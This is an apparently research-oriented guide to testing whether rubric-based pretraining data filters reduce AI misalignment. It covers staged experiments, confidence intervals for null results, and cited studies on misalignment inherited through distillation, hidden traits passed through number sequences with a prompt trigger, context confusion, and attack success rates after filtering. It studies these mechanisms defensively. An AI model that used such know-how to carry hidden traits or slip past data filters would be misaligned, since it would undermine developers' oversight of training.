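Each case in the study combined one model, one dataset and one kind of misbehavior. The researchers fitted the regression to 2,336 cases from 12 weaker models and tested it on 426 cases with five stronger models and new datasets.

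Much of the accuracy comes from knowing which misbehaviors are common, since a version that never looked at the dataset still scored 0.736. But developers usually want to know which of several datasets is more likely to cause a particular problem, and reading the data matters more for that. For a single kind of misbehavior, the average AUROC was 0.79 with the ratings and 0.70 without them.

Even at 0.801, the forecaster makes many errors. When the researchers balanced the test set so that misbehavior increased in half of the cases, it was right about 70% of the time. They tested it only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples and measured the outcomes with multiple-choice questions, so it may not work for pretraining or for behavior in conversation.

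Forecasting the result of a removal test is also harder than what they attempted. Many of their datasets were clearly different from each other, such as correct astronomy answers and sycophantic business advice, while a filtered dataset and its random control are nearly the same. If only 1% of documents are flagged, a sample of 200 would contain about two flagged documents. For now, a forecast can help a developer choose which datasets or rubrics to test first, but it can't show that a filter works.

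### A staged procedure

The substitute tests are most useful when run from cheapest to most expensive, with a rule at each stage for whether to stop. The plan below, for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, uses the prices above.

| Stage | What to run | H100 hours | Stop or revise the rubric if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Grade a million documents and have people check a few hundred | about 10 | The grades match people's labels no better than a keyword list or a quality score does |
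| Fine-tuning | Three arms of 12 runs, with the worst-scoring, random and best-scoring documents | a few | Clearly bad examples in the same format change the model, but the worst-scoring documents don't |
| Late training | The same three arms in a final billion tokens, then identical post-training | about 7,000 | The worst-scoring and best-scoring documents have the same effect, or any difference is too small to matter |
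| Full training | One or two runs with the filter and its control | 25,000 to 45,000 | The model becomes more misaligned by more than noise can explain, or loses too much ability |

The human check should include difficult cases as well as random documents. For the criterion about deceptive AI systems, the difficult cases could include a well-written story in which the machine gets caught and a dry technical report on detecting such deception. A judge that flags both is probably reacting to the topic.

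The fine-tuning stage needs an extra arm trained on examples written to be clearly harmful. If even these don't change the model's behavior, the problem is the format or the test, and the stage's results can't be used to judge the score. The developer should then move on to late training, where web documents can keep their natural form.

Late training accounts for most of the hours used before the full runs, mainly because of post-training. The 7,000 hours include about 490 for finding enough flagged text. With the 3-point variation between runs assumed earlier, 12 runs per arm can detect an effect of about 3.4 points. A developer who plans to filter documents rather than add them should also run midtraining on filtered data and on randomly reduced data, which takes about 1,800 hours per run, because the effect of adding documents late may be a misleading guide to the effect of removing them.

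The full-training stage includes 5,400 hours for scoring the whole corpus. The developer needs only one new run if they refill the filtered corpus from a reserve and already have a model trained on the full data to use as the random control. Tice and colleagues similarly avoided a run by using a model pretrained for an earlier study as their unfiltered baseline. A single run per arm is too noisy to confirm a 3-point improvement, but it can reveal a large reversal or a loss of ability that the shorter runs missed.

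## Reading null and reversed results

Suppose the developer finds that the filter makes no difference. Models trained without the flagged documents choose to forge the log 20% of the time, and so do models trained without an equal amount of randomly selected text. The score may be worthless, but the test may also have had too few runs, or the corpus too few flagged documents. The judge may have misapplied a good rubric, or the misbehavior may come from something no reader could find in the documents.

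Filtering can also make a model worse. This doesn't necessarily mean the score is backwards, because text that shows bad behavior may help a model learn to recognize that behavior or help post-training suppress it.

### What a null result rules out

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect worth having. With n runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two arms extends about

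1.96 × σ√(2/n)

to each side. If σ is 3 points, this is 8.3 points with one run per arm, 4.8 with three and 2.4 with 12. If 12 runs per arm show no difference, the filter probably doesn't change the misalignment rate by more than 2.4 points in either direction. A developer who would use the filter for a 2-point improvement still has no answer, and would need 18 runs per arm to narrow the interval to 2 points on each side.

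Even a perfect score will show little effect in a removal test if the corpus contains very little harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for toxic posts. When 4chan made up 10% of the data, the toxicity of the base model's output on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale. If the effect is proportional to the amount of toxic text, removing all such text from a corpus where it makes up 0.5% would lower toxicity by about 0.4 points. With σ at 3 points, detecting this difference would take almost 900 runs per arm.

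To check whether a null result is due to a scarcity of flagged documents, the developer can add more from a reserve until they are ten times as common, and add the same amount of random text in a control arm. If the misalignment rate rises relative to the control, the score identifies harmful text, but the original corpus has too little of it for filtering to matter. If the rate stays the same, scarcity is probably not the explanation.

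### Telling a bad rubric from a noisy judge

A good rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly. While choosing a judge for their harmfulness rubric, Maini and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B graded an article about a student's motorized sunglasses 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model graded a page of Christmas worksheets for preschoolers 3, citing illegal activity. A stronger model rated both texts safe. If a filter based on such grades has no effect, that is weak evidence about the rubric's quality.

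People can detect this problem by applying the same rubric to a few hundred documents. If they often disagree with the judge, the next step is to regrade the documents with a better judge and repeat the addition test. If they agree with the judge, and the test had enough runs and enough flagged documents, the rubric is more likely to be the cause. It may describe something that readers recognize easily but that has little effect on the model. The developer can then use influence scores to find the most influential documents in a sample and read them for features that the rubric leaves out.

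The judge may also be grading units of text that are too large, since a long, harmless document can contain one paragraph that matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained some models without the documents that a classifier labeled medical, and others on all the documents but with the medical tokens hidden. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the document-filtered model's performance on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the token-filtered model's with less than a 7,000th. A null result from grading whole documents might therefore change if the judge graded paragraphs.

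### When a judge removes the bad outputs and nothing changes

A judge can work as intended and still leave the cause of the misalignment in place. The clearest example comes from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a version called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then makes the student favor tokens that the teacher finds more likely. For an answer with tokens x₁ to x_N, it minimizes the average of

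Σᵢ [log p_student(xᵢ) − log p_teacher(xᵢ)],

where each probability depends on the tokens before xᵢ.

The researchers made their teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice. Each student started as an aligned copy of the same model and answered 240 harmless prompts on a wide range of topics. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every answer before the student trained on it, and the researchers kept only answers that scored above 60 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers. After three passes, the students had these misalignment rates:

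| Student | Unfiltered answers | Filtered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The same judge filtered the answers and graded the trained students, which should have made the filter look better than it was, but the filter still showed no benefit. Askin and colleagues conclude that the students became misaligned because the teacher's probabilities gradually shifted everything the students were inclined to write, not because the students repeated their own occasional bad answers.

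Another of their experiments makes it even less plausible that the text caused the misalignment. A Llama student learned to match a misaligned teacher's full set of probabilities on 2,000 mathematics problems with correct reference solutions. Its misalignment rate on medical and sports questions averaged 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When an aligned teacher supervised a misaligned Llama student, the student's rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, even though the training text was the unsafe answers that had originally misaligned it. In these experiments, the teacher determined whether the student became more or less misaligned, and the text affected the size of the change. Harmless answers to the general prompts, for example, transferred much more misalignment than mathematics did.

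A document judge is not given the teacher's probabilities, so a null result in distillation is not evidence against its rubric. This explanation is less relevant to pretraining, which mostly has no teacher, but models also learn from text that other models wrote. When the researchers fine-tuned students on only the text of the misaligned teachers' answers, after the same filtering, the students still gave misaligned answers 26% to 30% of the time. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers had no unfiltered version for comparison, and answers scoring just above 60 may have contained mildly bad advice.

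If a developer suspects the teacher, the most useful next run uses the same prompts with a teacher known to be aligned. For ordinary fine-tuning data, the equivalent is to have an aligned model write new answers to the same prompts.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then named cats as its favorite animal more often. They also found that students could inherit misalignment from number sequences, computer code or written reasoning produced by a misaligned teacher. No rubric could flag the numbers, because they contain no reference to cats or misconduct.

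*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes two explanations from later work. One is that tokens are entangled inside the model, so making a certain number more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely. The other is that the effect depends on the few positions in the data where the teacher and the student would predict different tokens. When researchers excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

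Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A LoRA adapter's rank determines how many weights it adds. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then measured how often the trained model mentioned wolves when asked about its favorite animal. The original model did so 8.9% of the time. The trained model's rate was 20.8% at rank 8, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32, and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

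The effect also depended on the system prompt. The model had trained with Qwen's default prompt, and removing that prompt during testing lowered the peak from 50.4% to 12.9%. The researchers think the word "Qwen" triggered the learned preference. A developer who tested with another prompt could get a null result even though training had changed the model.

These findings make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for a null result in pretraining, which updates all of a model's weights. They don't rule it out, because the experiments tested only preferences for things like animals, trees and bands in a few small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning is most plausible as an explanation when a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on text from a single misaligned source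 model.

### Misalignment from aligned data

Good advice can also become bad advice when a model applies it in the wrong context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples appropriate to their context, then asked questions for which the same behavior would be wrong. For example, they trained models to recommend keeping research data so that others could reproduce the results, then asked what to do with the personal data of an app's users.

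The researchers generated 1,000 training examples for each of three topics. A judge checked the examples for misalignment and generally flagged less than 1% of them, which they removed. The table shows the range of misalignment rates across the four models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
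| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The models misbehaved mainly on the questions matched to their training topic. On the questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, they never misbehaved more than 2% of the time. A developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the data was harmless.

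Bakman and colleagues explain the effect by the model representing the training and test questions similarly. If a layer multiplies a representation h by weights W, changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by hΔW. Similar representations therefore shift in similar ways, even if the questions have different right answers. They measured the average shift for the training questions and added it to the original model's representations of the test questions. This made the model give more misaligned answers than adding a random shift did.

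They also fine-tuned models while making the representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions. This reduced misalignment in most cases, which supports the explanation. But these models learned the training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may account for part of the reduction.

The researchers built the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice. They did find a case in Dolly, the public instruction dataset. They selected 391 harmless examples about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these were more willing to rank job applicants by age, disability or religion than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

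A rubric could penalize text whose advice would be harmful in another context, but it would then penalize almost all advice. Adding data is a more practical way to diagnose the problem. On the privacy questions, adding 50 aligned examples about privacy brought misalignment back to its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. If a few examples from the affected area remove the problem, the model was probably applying advice in the wrong context, which no filter would have caught.

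Models can also combine harmless facts into harmful answers. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed statements like "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, since a patient might need to know them, and advice on which drug to use to cause heart failure as harmful. After they removed all the harmful statements, the models could still work backward from the harmless ones. One kind of attack obtained harmful advice 30.6% of the time, and further harmless fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.2%.

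Removing everything that mentioned a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero and lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. The rubric could be changed to catch the cause, but only by discarding a lot of useful knowledge.

### When keeping only the safest text backfires

In the best-known reversal involving a graded rubric, Maini and colleagues' model became easier to attack when they pretrained it only on text graded 0. Adding other kinds of text then more than reversed the increase:

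| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text graded 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing requests based on text graded 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on those dialogues | 20.0% |
| Plus tags marking harmful text | about 8% |

All of these models had gone through safety training and then fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks almost never succeeded against the models the researchers compared at that stage. The table therefore measures how well the safety training survived further fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the filtered base model was more harmful to begin with.

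Training on less text may also have contributed, but we can't tell because Maini and colleagues don't report token counts for the arms. Chance could explain some of the increase too. If each rate comes from a single training run and σ is about 3 points, noise could easily produce a 5-point difference. The fall from 38.8% to about 8% is too large to be noise, but it combines the effects of several changes.

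The filter was also much stricter than "safe text only" suggests. The rubric gives 1 point for mild profanity or a casual mention of a stressful topic, and 2 points for sarcasm, a brief reference to politics or religion, or mild medical advice without a disclaimer. The researchers used the higher of two classifiers' grades to miss as little harmful text as possible, but this also increases false alarms. Keeping only text graded 0 therefore removes a lot of text unrelated to attacks.

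The benchmarks show no sign that training on text graded 0 damaged the model's general abilities. The average score was 42.7%, compared with 42.8% for raw data. But the benchmarks mostly test science, common sense and mathematics, so they could miss a loss of the knowledge about crime, drugs or conflict that helps a model recognize a dangerous request.

### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

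Li, Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether bad pretraining data can help post-training. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total, training two models with different seeds for each mix. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

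These are the toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a test with harmless and hateful prompts about demographic groups:

| Method | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After any of these methods, the model trained on the 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Its advantage ranged from less than 2 points with supervised fine-tuning to 20 with weak steering. A developer who tested only the base models would have concluded that removing the text helps.

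Strong steering harms a model's general language ability, and it did more harm to the model trained on 4chan. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan model and medium steering of the clean model, because the weak steering did slightly less damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 versus 28.3), but both models scored about 20 on a second test. With DPO, which did about equal damage to both models, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests.

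Li, Chen and colleagues propose that a model with little exposure to toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixing it with unrelated concepts. They measure this mixing as the entanglement of a feature i,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a unit vector giving the direction of a feature inside the model. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activations were about 1 percentage point better at recognizing toxic text when the training data had included 25% 4chan. If toxicity has a cleaner direction of its own, post-training can presumably suppress it with less effect on everything else.

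In this experiment, the models trained on more toxic text also trained on more text overall and on more informal conversation, which is an important confound. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens as the share of 4chan increased. A comparison arm with the same amount of text from a polite forum instead of 4chan would have shown whether toxicity itself mattered.

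A test of resistance to attacks is less convincing. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on 4chan and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The researchers also labeled text by its source instead of grading it, and toxicity is a much narrower problem than misalignment.

### What later experiments add

Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing text doesn't always make a model harder to control. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

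They argue that this is compatible with the toxicity findings. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in hurtful ways, so the model can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognize it. In line with this, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, where both kinds of text were unfamiliar.

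Stories about deceptive AI systems seem closer to toxicity than to medicine. A model would also learn nearly all the words in the warehouse story from honest stories about software. This makes it more plausible that filtering such stories could weaken post-training, though Rathi and Radford did not test this.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic passages instead of removing them. A language model finds the passages in a corpus and rewrites them while keeping their meaning. They report that training on the rewritten corpus makes models less toxic. This shows that rewriting can work, but it doesn't show whether the resulting models are easier or harder to improve in post-training.

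Li, Tang and colleagues found that rewriting can also fail. In their invented world, attacks still succeeded 43% of the time when the text described harmful uses of drugs as dangerous, and 62% after further fine-tuning. Inserting short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the filtered text lowered these rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while keeping accuracy on harmless questions at 75%. This suggests that practice at recognizing harm can make up for some of filtering's shortcomings. However, they also changed post-training to match, so that the model kept monitoring its own answers.

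### The run that separates the explanations

Three explanations for a reversal remain once the developer has ruled out noise and differences in the amount of data. The model may need examples of bad behavior to recognize it. Post-training may work better on behavior that the model already represents clearly. Or the flagged documents may have contained useful information unrelated to the bad behavior.

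The most informative additional run replaces the flagged documents with neutral rewrites, which keep the topic, facts and style but remove the bad behavior without commenting on it. In the warehouse story, the owners would replace the scheduling program and the program would do nothing about it. Maini and colleagues' rewrites are unsuitable because they also explain why the original content is harmful, which could teach recognition.

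Let K be the documents that the filter keeps. U is new unflagged text, N is the neutral rewrites and W is the original flagged documents, all with the same number of tokens. P is again post-training. If filtering makes the model worse, M(P(K plus U)) is higher than M(P(K plus W)), and the difference splits into two parts:

M(P(K plus U)) − M(P(K plus W)) = [M(P(K plus U)) − M(P(K plus N))] + [M(P(K plus N)) − M(P(K plus W))].

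The first bracket is the benefit of the useful information in the flagged documents, and the second is the benefit of the bad behavior itself. Suppose the misalignment rate is 16% with new text and 12% with the original documents. If the rate is 13% with the rewrites, useful information accounts for 3 of the 4 points. If it is 15%, the bad behavior accounts for 3 points, and removing it was probably a mistake. Only the arm with the rewrites has to be added, because K plus W is the full data and K plus U is the filtered data after refilling. But telling 13% from 15% takes as many runs as detecting any other 2-point effect.

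The second bracket includes both of the other explanations. To separate them, the developer can test whether the base models trained on N and W recognize misaligned text equally well. If they do, but post-training improves the model trained on W more, poor recognition is not the cause. If the model trained on N recognizes misaligned text less well, the developer can add labeled examples of it to post-training in both arms. If the gap then closes, that would mean post-training can supply what the filter removed.

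For toxicity, the second explanation currently has the most support because Li, Chen and colleagues found a reversal with several post-training methods. However, the extra text in their toxic arms makes this evidence less certain. The first explanation is closely related, since a clearer internal representation should also help with recognition. Lost information clearly matters when a filter is as broad as the strictest one in the invented drug world. Nobody seems to have run the neutral-rewrite comparison for an alignment rubric, so a developer who sees a reversal can't yet assume any of the three explanations.

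### Result patterns and next runs

The table applies if every arm had the same post-training and the developer chose the deciding test in advance. "No effect" means no difference between the filter and its size-matched random control.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, with a wide confidence interval | None about the score | More runs per arm |
| No effect, with a narrow interval and few flagged documents | The filter isn't worth using on this corpus | Add ten times as many flagged documents |
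| No effect even with many flagged documents, and people disagree with the judge's grades | The judge is unreliable, and the rubric remains untested | Regrade with a better judge or by paragraph, then repeat the addition test |
| No effect even with many flagged documents, people agree with the grades, and clearly harmful examples do change the model | The rubric misses what drives this behavior in this model | Revise the rubric using influence scores, then repeat the addition test |
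| The model still misbehaves after filtering, and people find nothing wrong with the remaining data | The cause may be a teacher, the source of the text or behavior carried over from another context | Replace the teacher or source model, or add about 50 good examples from the affected area |
| The best-scoring and worst-scoring documents both improve behavior, as in OpenAI's follow-up | The direction of the score doesn't explain the improvement | Add the same amount of unrelated text |
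| The filter is worse than the full data but no worse than random removal | Having less data may be the cause | Refill the filtered data so that every arm trains on the same amount |
| The filter helps when it removes little and hurts when it removes a lot | The score may work only at the extreme end of its range | Random removal at the higher fraction |
| The filter helps the base model but hurts the finished assistant | The flagged documents may make post-training more effective | Neutral rewrites, and a second kind of post-training |
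| The filter is worse than random removal both before and after post-training | The filter removes something useful, or the ranking is backwards | Neutral rewrites, and an arm without the best-scoring documents |
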